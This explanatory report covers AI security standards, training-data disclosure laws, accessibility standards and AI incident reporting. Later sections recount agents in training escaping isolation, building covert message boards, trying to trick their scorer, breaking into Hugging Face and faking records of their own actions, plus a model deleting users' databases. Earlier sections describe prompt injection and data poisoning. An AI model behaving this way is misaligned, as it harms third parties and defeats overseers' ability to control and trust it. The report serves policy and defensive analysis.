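Disclosure laws for training data borrow less from existing standards. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with the first disclosures dating from 1 January 2026, according to Terms.law (2026). The summary covers several things that a datasheet also covers, such as the sources, the dates of collection and whether the data includes personal information. The AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In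 its template, the Commission asks them to name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites.

Both laws require a summary of the training data, but not a licence history for each dataset. A developer could complete either summary without knowing that one of its datasets came with the wrong licence.

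## Security standards for AI systems

Records of training data matter for security as well as licensing. If someone tampers with a website that AI developers scrape, each developer needs to know whether it trained its model on the altered pages. The main security standards never required such records, because ordinary software isn't trained on web pages.

### What general standards left out

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international management-system standard for information security. A company lists what it has to protect, assesses the risks, chooses from 93 controls and can hire an auditor to certify the result. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework organises similar work under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers how programmers write, check and repair code. All three still apply to AI companies, because someone with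 a stolen password can copy a model as easily as a customer list.

But AI systems can fail in ways these documents didn't cover. An attacker who slips bad examples into the training data can change a model's behaviour without touching any code, which engineers call data poisoning. Attackers can also steal a model's weights, which fit on a few disks and hold the result of training that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if the server is secure, they can learn about a model or its training data by asking it many questions.

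Agents are harder to secure because a language model takes in both its instructions and the data it processes as text, whereas a conventional program can keep them separate. An agent that reads an email with hidden instructions may therefore follow them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Agents can also cause a breach with no attacker involved, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a control incident if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to do it. Their voluntary practices for control incidents refer to the Cybersecurity Framework throughout, so a security team can handle these incidents partly with the procedures it already has for intruders.

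### ETSI's baseline, stage by stage

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a 16-page standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on guidelines from the British and US cyber security agencies and on a British government code of practice. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

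The text has 13 principles, which ETSI divides into 72 provisions across five stages of a system's life. Most provisions name who is responsible. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators run it, and data custodians control the data. A company that adapts a model and runs it in-house is both developer and operator.

Suppose a shop wants an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. The standard would apply to it roughly as follows:

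| Stage | Requirement | What an assessor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give the agent only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess their risk | The refund limit, and the reasons for it |
| Development | Document where public training data came from and how the model uses it | Web addresses and collection dates |
| Development | Release hashes of any model components supplied to others | The hashes, which the assessor can recalculate |
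| Deployment | Tell users how the system will use and store their data, and how it might fail | The notice that customers and staff receive |
| Maintenance | Log what the system and its users do | Logs from a week the assessor picks |
| End of life | Involve the data custodian and securely delete data and settings | Deletion records and the custodian's approval |

The first row matters most for prompt injection. If the agent can refund at most $50 without a person's approval, a malicious email can't make the agent pay out $5,000, however well the attacker words it.

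The last column is an interpretation, because the standard mostly doesn't specify what counts as proof. ETSI left that to a companion document, TS 104 216, which techUK said in January 2026 was still in development. Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, covers collecting evidence continually while a system runs. ETSI presents this as a way to support compliance with the EU AI Act.

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain "shall", the word that standards bodies use for a requirement. The other 23 contain only "should", which makes them recommendations. Four of the six provisions on testing are recommendations, including the one on using independent testers. Three of the four provisions on monitoring are also recommendations. The standard requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they read them.

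That fits poorly with the research. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems. ETSI accepts that "a higher level of risk will remain" even after a company applies controls, but it recommends new security tests after a major update rather than requiring them.

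Some of the requirements are also vague. Developers must protect confidential weights with "proportionate protections", which could mean anything from a password to an isolated data centre. The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of the 72 provisions does. Developers and operators must ensure that a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and no one yet knows how to guarantee this for an agent that reads untrusted text. Even so, an organisation with no AI security staff would learn a lot from the list, and its IT department would be familiar with most of the work.

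### NIST's profiles, overlays and taxonomy

NIST has added AI material to its existing documents instead of writing a single baseline. In July 2024 it published SP 800-218A, a profile that extends the Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI. SP 800-218A recommends that developers protect training data and model weights from unauthorised access and changes. It also recommends checking the integrity of data before using it to train or test a model, a practice with no direct counterpart in the original framework. A draft Cyber AI Profile, published in December 2025, extends the Cybersecurity Framework to AI and also covers using AI for defence and coping with attackers who use it.

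Neither document tells a security team exactly which settings to change. NIST's control overlays are supposed to do that. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand controls that federal agencies already have to use, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
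- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- running a single agent
- running several agents together
- developing AI

The project has moved slowly. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In October 2026 the project's page still listed no complete overlay, and its latest news was the project's change of name. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) also proposed mapping the catalogue to SP 800-218A, "resources pending". An agency that wants to deploy AI agents now must work out for itself how the existing controls apply.

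The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is further along. NIST (2025) published the previous edition in March 2025, and on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the next one, which focuses on attacks against agents and indexes them separately. Comments are due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The broad classes include poisoning, evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it), privacy attacks and abuse.

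The taxonomy contains no requirements, but its definitions make other documents easier to use. If a tester reports a "poisoning" risk and the developer thinks the word covers malicious prompts, the developer will fix the wrong problem. ETSI's principle on threats cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, which was already out of date when ETSI adopted the standard.

### Signed models and bills of materials

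A company that downloads a model needs to know that nobody changed it on the way. The hashes that ETSI requires help only if they come from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash next to it. A signature solves this in the same way as a Content Credential, by tying the hashes to the developer's key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the resulting list. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue. A signed model can still be unsafe, for instance if someone poisoned its training data.

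A bill of materials lists what a product contains. Software companies took the idea more seriously after December 2021, when a severe flaw was disclosed in Log4j, a small free component that programmers had built into a huge number of products. Many companies didn't know whether they were using it. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and their versions to the list. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have had fields for these since 2023 and 2024 respectively.

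If researchers later find that a popular dataset was poisoned, a company with such a list can search it for that dataset in minutes. But the list is only as good as what suppliers disclose, and the GovAI FactSheets showed that many vendors know little about the data used to train the models they build on.

### Reporting a flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They report it privately, the company prepares a fix, and then both publish. Many researchers allow 90 days, so that the company can't delay indefinitely. The flaw gets a CVE identifier, a public serial number that lets everyone refer to the same problem. It also gets a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

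Some AI flaws fit this procedure well. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 and fixed it before the researchers published the details. The flaw affected one product from one company, and the harm was a loss of confidentiality.

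Suppose a researcher finds a phrasing that makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice in 2% of attempts. If the company tries it 20 times, it has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong and closing the report. The severity score doesn't help either, because it measures harms such as data loss, not injury to a patient who follows bad advice. Retraining might cut the rate to 0.1%, but there is no faulty line of code to replace and no version that is definitely free of the flaw. The same phrasing may also work on other companies' models, so the researcher would have to decide whom to tell, and publishing it after 90 days could expose users of all of them.

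ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy but doesn't define a vulnerability, so a company could exclude behavioural flaws and still comply. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed an alternative with a standard report form for AI flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company. The form would be the easiest part to adopt. It could include how many times a researcher tried to trigger the flaw and how often it worked, and CVE records have no standard field for either.

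### Do adopters suffer fewer breaches?

ISO counted more than 70,000 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates worldwide at the end of 2022. No comparable count exists for EN 304 223, and no published study has compared breaches at companies that do and don't follow it.

The closest evidence comes from general cybersecurity. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic protections, and the government reports that those with the protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Organisations that seek certification are probably more careful in other ways too, which must explain some of the gap. But the protections, such as installing updates promptly, block common attacks, so it would be surprising if they had no effect.

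For AI, the most quoted figure comes from IBM, which sells security products. In 2025 it surveyed 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure can't show how much the controls help, because they may have been nearly as rare among organisations whose AI systems weren't breached.

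### A legal route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Several of them began as voluntary practices. *Cyber Resilience Act and Horizontal Standards* (D'Amato, 2025) lists a software bill of materials, a coordinated disclosure policy, regular security tests and products that are secure by default. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting since 11 September 2026, and the Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

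The first standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the Commission requested it in February 2025. ISO standards typically take three years. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning, for products as different as routers, browsers and smart door locks. It is another standard about process. D'Amato, who was drafting two related standards, described the draft in 2025 as high-level, setting goals, inputs and minimum outcomes. The planned standard on handling vulnerabilities would be more detailed, with criteria "fit for a presumption of conformity".

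That presumption would give a voluntary standard its legal value. Under the European Union's *Article 27 Presumption of conformity* (2024), it applies only once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, and only to the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's announcement does not mention a citation. Until there is one, a manufacturer can use the new standard to organise its work and evidence, but must still show that the result meets the Act.

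More than 30 other standards are in preparation. Poireault reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) that ETSI had put 17 into its approval process by August. One draft, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), covers a type of product that often runs on AI. According to D'Amato, the standard with a general catalogue of security controls is due by 30 October 2027, only six weeks before manufacturers have to comply.

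Under a rule reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, if the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the necessary level of protection. In a recital, the European Union (2024) adds that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly doesn't cover online services that don't support a product, which include many chatbots.

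EN 304 223 has no such legal role. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists "None" under related directives and regulations in its catalogue entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Following all 72 provisions would give a manufacturer good material for its risk assessment, but no presumption of conformity with either Act.

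## Accessibility standards and their record since 1999

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) describe how to build websites that disabled people can use. W3C published the first version in May 1999 as voluntary guidance, and governments have been writing the guidelines into law since. Most of the website requirements in one ETSI standard come from WCAG, and that standard has a role in law, unlike ETSI's security baseline for AI. There are now enough statutes, lawsuits and measurements to see what happened next, which nobody can yet do for an AI standard.

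### How WCAG works

WCAG's four principles are that content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Robust content works with different browsers and with tools such as screen readers, which read a page aloud. Version 2.2, from October 2023, divides the principles into 13 guidelines and 86 success criteria. W3C's 2021 draft of that version, *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2*, describes the criteria as testable statements that don't depend on any particular technology. W3C puts advice on specific technologies in separate documents so that it can update the advice without reopening the standard.

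Each criterion has a level of A, AA or AAA. Level A covers the most basic barriers, such as a form that works only with a mouse. AA adds requirements that most websites can reasonably meet, and AAA is the strictest. To conform at AA, a page must meet all 55 criteria at levels A and AA. Most laws use AA. W3C advises against requiring AAA for whole websites because some content can't meet it.

Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, is about text that is too faint. The contrast between text and background must be at least 4.5:1, or 3:1 for large text. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives the formula:

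contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). To find a colour's luminance, software divides its red, green and blue values by 255. It then converts each result, c, to ((c + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, with a simpler rule for very dark values, and adds the three converted values, weighting red by 0.2126, green by 0.7152 and blue by 0.0722.

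A grey with red, green and blue values of 119 has a luminance of 0.1845. On a white background its contrast is 1.05/0.2345, or 4.48:1, which fails the 4.5:1 minimum. A grey with values of 118 has a contrast of 4.54:1 and passes. Hardly anyone could see the difference, but W3C doesn't allow rounding, so even 4.499:1 fails.

The 4.5:1 threshold accounts for vision loss. Older standards for computer screens set 3:1 as the minimum for people with normal vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, so the minimum for them is 3 × 1.5, or 4.5:1. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives the AAA threshold of 7:1. The formula is imperfect because browsers can draw a thin font much fainter than its specified colour. But two people who check the same colours will get the same answer, whereas the two banks could both follow NIST's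 framework and disagree about whether a model is fair.

Other criteria need more judgement. For example, an image must have a text alternative that serves the same purpose. Software can find an image with no description, but it can't reliably tell whether a description is right.

### From recommendation to law

W3C calls its finished standards recommendations and has no power to enforce them. Legislators and regulators have used WCAG in several ways:

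| Law | Who has to comply | How it uses WCAG |
|---|---|---|
| Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act | Federal agencies | Rules from 2000 drew on WCAG 1.0; since January 2018 they have required WCAG 2.0 AA |
| EU Web Accessibility Directive (2016) | Public bodies | Through the European standard EN 301 549, which includes WCAG 2.1 AA |
| European Accessibility Act (2019) | Businesses such as online shops, banks and e-book sellers, since 28 June 2025 | Repeats the four principles without naming WCAG |
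| US Justice Department rule (2024) | State and local governments | Requires WCAG 2.1 AA from 2027 or 2028 |

ETSI and the other two European standards bodies first published the accessibility standard EN 301 549 in 2014 to help public buyers. The Commission later cited it in the Official Journal, so a public body that follows it is presumed to comply with the Web Accessibility Directive. A revised version is meant to do the same for the European Accessibility Act, but it was unfinished when the Act began to apply.

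The US rule took much longer. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) recounts its history. The department asked for comments in 2010 and again in 2016, withdrew both efforts in 2017 and issued the rule in April 2024. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the department moved it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts now have until 26 April 2028.

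The department said it had overestimated how many staff governments could spare and what the available technology could do, as generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. It estimated that the delay would save about $2.8 billion over ten years, but could not quantify the lost benefits. It may also propose changes to the rule. Seyfarth's *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Website Accessibility Deadlines for Governmental Entities* (2026) warns that litigation risks remain because the general duty not to discriminate still applies.

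One of the department's arguments matters for any law that adopts a standard. The rule adopts the fixed 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, but that text links to explanatory pages that W3C can edit at any time. The department said that these pages alter the requirements, so governments could be sued without fair notice. This seems overstated, because W3C treats the pages as guidance, not as requirements. Its page on contrast does record one change to the formula, a 2021 correction that raised the threshold for very dark values from 0.03928 to 0.04045. No colour value on the 0 to 255 scale falls between the two thresholds, so the correction changed no results.

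A law that names a specific version of a standard falls behind when the standard is updated. W3C reduces this problem by making new versions backward compatible. According to e-Include's *WCAG 2.2 explained*, a page that meets version 2.2 also meets a contract that asks for 2.1. AI standards rarely guarantee that new versions will be backward compatible.

The United States still has no technical rule for private businesses' websites, though Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) discusses what the extension might mean for a future one. Businesses instead face lawsuits over website accessibility. Plaintiffs filed more than 2,000 in federal court every year from 2018 to 2024, and settlements commonly require businesses to follow WCAG.

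### A million home pages a year

WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of the top million websites every February since 2019. Its software, WAVE, counts errors very likely to break a level A or AA criterion. The percentages below come from Ott's *This Still Not for Everyone*. The first error count is calculated backward from the 2.1% rise that WebAIM (2020) reported.

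| Year | Errors per home page | Home pages with a detected failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 60 | 97.8% |
| 2020 | 60.9 | 98.1% |
| 2021 | 51.4 | 97.4% |
| 2022 | 50.8 | 96.8% |
| 2023 | 50.0 | 96.3% |
| 2024 | 56.8 | 95.9% |
| 2025 | 51.0 | 94.8% |
| 2026 | 56.1 | 95.9% |

Full compliance is rarer than the last column suggests. WebAIM said in 2020 that software could detect only 25% to 35% of possible failures. HTTP Archive (2025), which runs a similar survey with different tools, cites a British government comparison in which every popular tool found fewer than half of the errors.

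Most of the failures are simple. *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (Agiledrop, 2026) reports that six types make up 96% of detected errors, and that low-contrast text appears on 83.9% of home pages. A designer can fix low contrast by choosing a darker grey. For these errors at least, the main obstacle can't be that the standard is too vague or too difficult.

The figures look more favourable when errors are measured against page size. The share of home page elements with an error roughly halved, from 7.6% in 2019 to 3.9% in 2026, because the average page grew from 782 elements to 1,437. WebAIM (2025) warns against relying on this measure, because developers can lower it by adding elements that do nothing for users. Someone using a screen reader still meets about as many barriers per page as before. The pass mark is also strict, since a single error fails a page.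 In 2025, nearly a quarter of pages had five or fewer errors.

Government websites do much better. In 2026, sites with .gov addresses averaged 18.5 errors and those with .edu addresses 23.0, according to QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2026). Federal agencies have had to follow accessibility rules since 2001, which probably made some difference. But government pages also carry few advertisements and sell little, and pages with advertising or shopping tend to have more errors. When WebAIM grouped websites by subject instead of address in 2025, government sites averaged 37.2 errors and personal finance sites 37.7, although most finance companies are private.

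The overall trend is even harder to credit to any one cause. WebAIM has changed the source of its list and some of its tests since 2019. Its sample is worldwide, while each law covers one jurisdiction and often only some kinds of organisation. The European Accessibility Act had applied for only eight months when WebAIM ran its 2026 scan, so the rise in errors that year is little evidence of the Act's effect. No one knows how bad the web would be without WCAG. The series does show that a free, precise standard, backed by statutes and thousands of lawsuits, was not enough to make the typical popular home page comply.

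WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* attributes the problem less to missing techniques than to how easily organisations overlook disabled users. The contrast figures fit this explanation, since proven fixes have been available for years.

### Websites written by AI

Agiledrop reports that WebAIM linked the 2026 setback to larger pages, third-party code and "automated or AI-assisted coding practices". AI may well have contributed, but the scan didn't record who or what wrote each page. The rise in errors was also larger between 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people were building websites with AI agents.

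*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, running four language models, by having them build 90 websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals. The prompts described the features but didn't mention accessibility. Some errors appear only after a user opens a menu or fills in a form, so the researchers used software to work through each finished site and ran three automated checkers as it did so.

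All 90 sites failed the contrast criterion, and they averaged 80 faulty elements each. That average isn't comparable to WebAIM's 56 errors, which are for a single page. Eighty of the 90 sites passed every test of the functions the prompt asked for. The model mentioned accessibility in nearly half of the runs with readable reasoning, but no agent ran an accessibility check.

The researchers then repeated 24 of the builds after giving the agent a "skill", a file of instructions to audit its work for accessibility. On their 100-point scale, which combines the share of faulty elements with the number of different criteria broken, the average rose from 88 to 92. But the score for working features fell from 97 to 78. A narrower skill, with scripts for checking contrast, cut the share of elements with contrast errors from 12.5% to 4.0% and did much less damage to the features, which scored 94.

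Some repairs also created new barriers. Agents gave buttons longer hidden labels to help screen readers, but the labels no longer matched the visible words, so a person using speech control might say "Home" and get no response. Three blind testers tried three pairs of sites, with and without the general skill. They found fewer problems with the skill in five of the nine comparisons, the same number in three and more in one. The group was very small, but *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026), a review of more than 30 studies, found that evaluations often didn't directly involve disabled users.

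People don't necessarily write more accessible code than language models do. *Human or LLM?* (2025) compared existing websites with versions recreated by language models. Huq and colleagues summarise such earlier work as finding that AI-written code is slightly more accessible than human code, though still poor.

The choice of model affects accessibility, but rankings change. For its AIMAC benchmark, the GAAD Foundation, a charity that promotes digital accessibility, had 37 models write 28 kinds of web page without accessibility instructions. OpenAI's models took the top four places in the January 2026 results, but in the later study by Huq and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest average of the four models. No model in AIMAC reached a perfect score, and 83% of the violations were contrast errors.

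Low contrast should be among the easiest faults for a developer of coding agents to remove, since the agent can calculate the contrast ratio for every piece of text before it finishes. The agents in the study had the tools to do this but didn't use them until someone told them to.

### Chatbots and supplier reports

WCAG also applies to the web pages and apps through which people use chatbots. A reply usually appears a few words at a time, and a blind user won't know it has arrived unless the page's code makes the screen reader announce it. WCAG has had a criterion for such updates since 2018, but a chatbot could meet it and still be tiring to use, for instance if the screen reader announces every fragment separately. WebAIM's scan covers only home pages, so it doesn't test these conversations.

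Suppliers often describe their products' accessibility in a conformance report, which lists whether the product supports each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Google (2025) published one for Vertex Model Monitoring, a service for monitoring AI models in use, and listed the browser and screen readers it had tested with. Suppliers assess their own products in these reports, as vendors do in a GovAI FactSheet. But a buyer can test a claim about one criterion much more easily than a claim such as "90% response accuracy".

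### The accessiBe case

The company accessiBe sells accessWidget, an automated tool that customers add to a website with a short piece of code. The tool uses AI to change the page in the visitor's browser, for example by describing images, and leaves the underlying site unchanged. In its advertising, accessiBe claimed that the tool could make any website comply with WCAG.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle charges that it had falsely claimed its automated tool could make any website meet the WCAG accessibility standard. The commission said the tool had failed to make basic parts of some customers' websites accessible, including menus, headings and images. It also accused the company of presenting paid reviews as independent opinions. The final order, approved that April, bars accessiBe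 from making the WCAG claim about its automated products unless it has evidence.

The commission needed a specific claim that it could test against WCAG and show to be false. It didn't need an AI law or the power to enforce WCAG. A regulator would find it much harder to disprove a company's advertised claim of "responsible AI" because the claim is less specific.

The settlement money came too late for customers who had bought accessiBe's tool to avoid being sued. In 2021 a blind man sued the eyewear retailer Eyebobs over its website, which already used the tool.

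## Reporting incidents and near misses

Anyone can test a website's contrast from outside, but a failure inside an AI company's test environment is usually visible only to the company. Outsiders find out when the company tells them or when the damage reaches somebody else. A reporting scheme sets out whom the company should tell, about what and how soon. It has six steps:

- **Detection:** a person or a piece of monitoring software notices that something has gone wrong.
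- **Threshold:** a definition separates events that the company should report from those it may keep to itself.
- **Deadline:** a clock starts, normally when the company becomes aware of the event rather than when the event happens.
- **Recipient:** the report goes to a regulator, a neutral third party, the victim or the public.
- **Investigation:** the company or an outsider works out the cause.
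- **Sharing:** other developers learn enough to avoid the same failure.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Reporting laws mostly deal with formal reports, and they are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026.

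### Records built from the news

Anyone can submit a news article or other published account to the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, so it doesn't depend on companies to report incidents. Editors group all accounts of the same event under one number. The database covers events in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. An allegation is enough, so a company can't stay out of the database by refusing to comment. But journalists rarely see a company's logs, and entries often don't identify which version of a model failed or which safeguard should have prevented the failure.

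The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a form that governments and other organisations can adopt so that their records are comparable. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, covering what happened, who was harmed and how badly, and what kind of system was involved. The OECD calls an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed, so a near miss would normally be a hazard. The framework sets no deadline and does not require companies to report. It influences practice through other schemes. For example, the European Commission wants its own incident monitoring to align with the OECD's wherever possible, according to the law firm Freshfields.

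The OECD also runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news stories. In July 2026 it picked up reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. The entry, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), includes an AI-generated explanation that this was an incident because the harm was real and the model's role in it was "pivotal". Sorting stories this way is fast and cheap, but the software works from the article, so a journalist's mistake can end up in the record.

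### The federal definitions

On 20 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The three agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight the operator had imposed. It can occur during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

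The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, because the agencies count the attacker's text as an instruction. It is otherwise broad, and an agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm without permission.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
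| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; contain the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify government; share information publicly |

Preparation includes running drills, giving outsiders a way to report a problem, and finding independent evaluators before anything goes wrong. The agencies also advise companies to assume that AI agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

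The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime, so two companies could disagree about whether the same action was "significant". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the work of responding.

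### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agencies published their practices three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to training runs in May. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. On 12 May one of them left a note for others in a shared service for installing software, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May.

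On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the agents' messages, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage didn't know that agents had been using the service as a message board, or what that implied.

By 8 July agents had built another board. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened next: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had been given impossible hacking tasks and wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues. They took over servers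 and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some agents recognised that this was outside their task but carried on, while others refused.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. It announced the breach on 16 July and said it had notified law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and its investigators linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later it was still unclear whether OpenAI had told US federal authorities, according to The National (2026). The FBI declined to comment.

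OpenAI had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI made this estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for.

Staff had already seen the first signs in May, so a better monitor would have solved only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers set clear rules for escalating concerns and practise them regularly. OpenAI says it is now clarifying who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't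 show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### One case, several thresholds

**California.** SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four types of incident:

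- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Under the law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last type of incident could apply. That type also excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

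In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills, not deception, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. But it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and with no injuries and little financial loss, it was hard to argue that the break-in showed a greater risk of catastrophe. California officials later said that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

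The August investigation's findings make it easier to argue that the incident met the deception condition. Agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful fakes in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. Whether the incident pointed to catastrophic risk remains an open question, though OpenAI made it harder to dismiss by calling the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. Arnold and Llerena see the reporting requirement as circular, because officials need a report to judge whether an incident points to a greater risk, but the company has to file one only if it does.

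Even a mandatory report would have given California little information. It has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but not how the agents escaped or why nobody acted on the signs in May.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of limited private data doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

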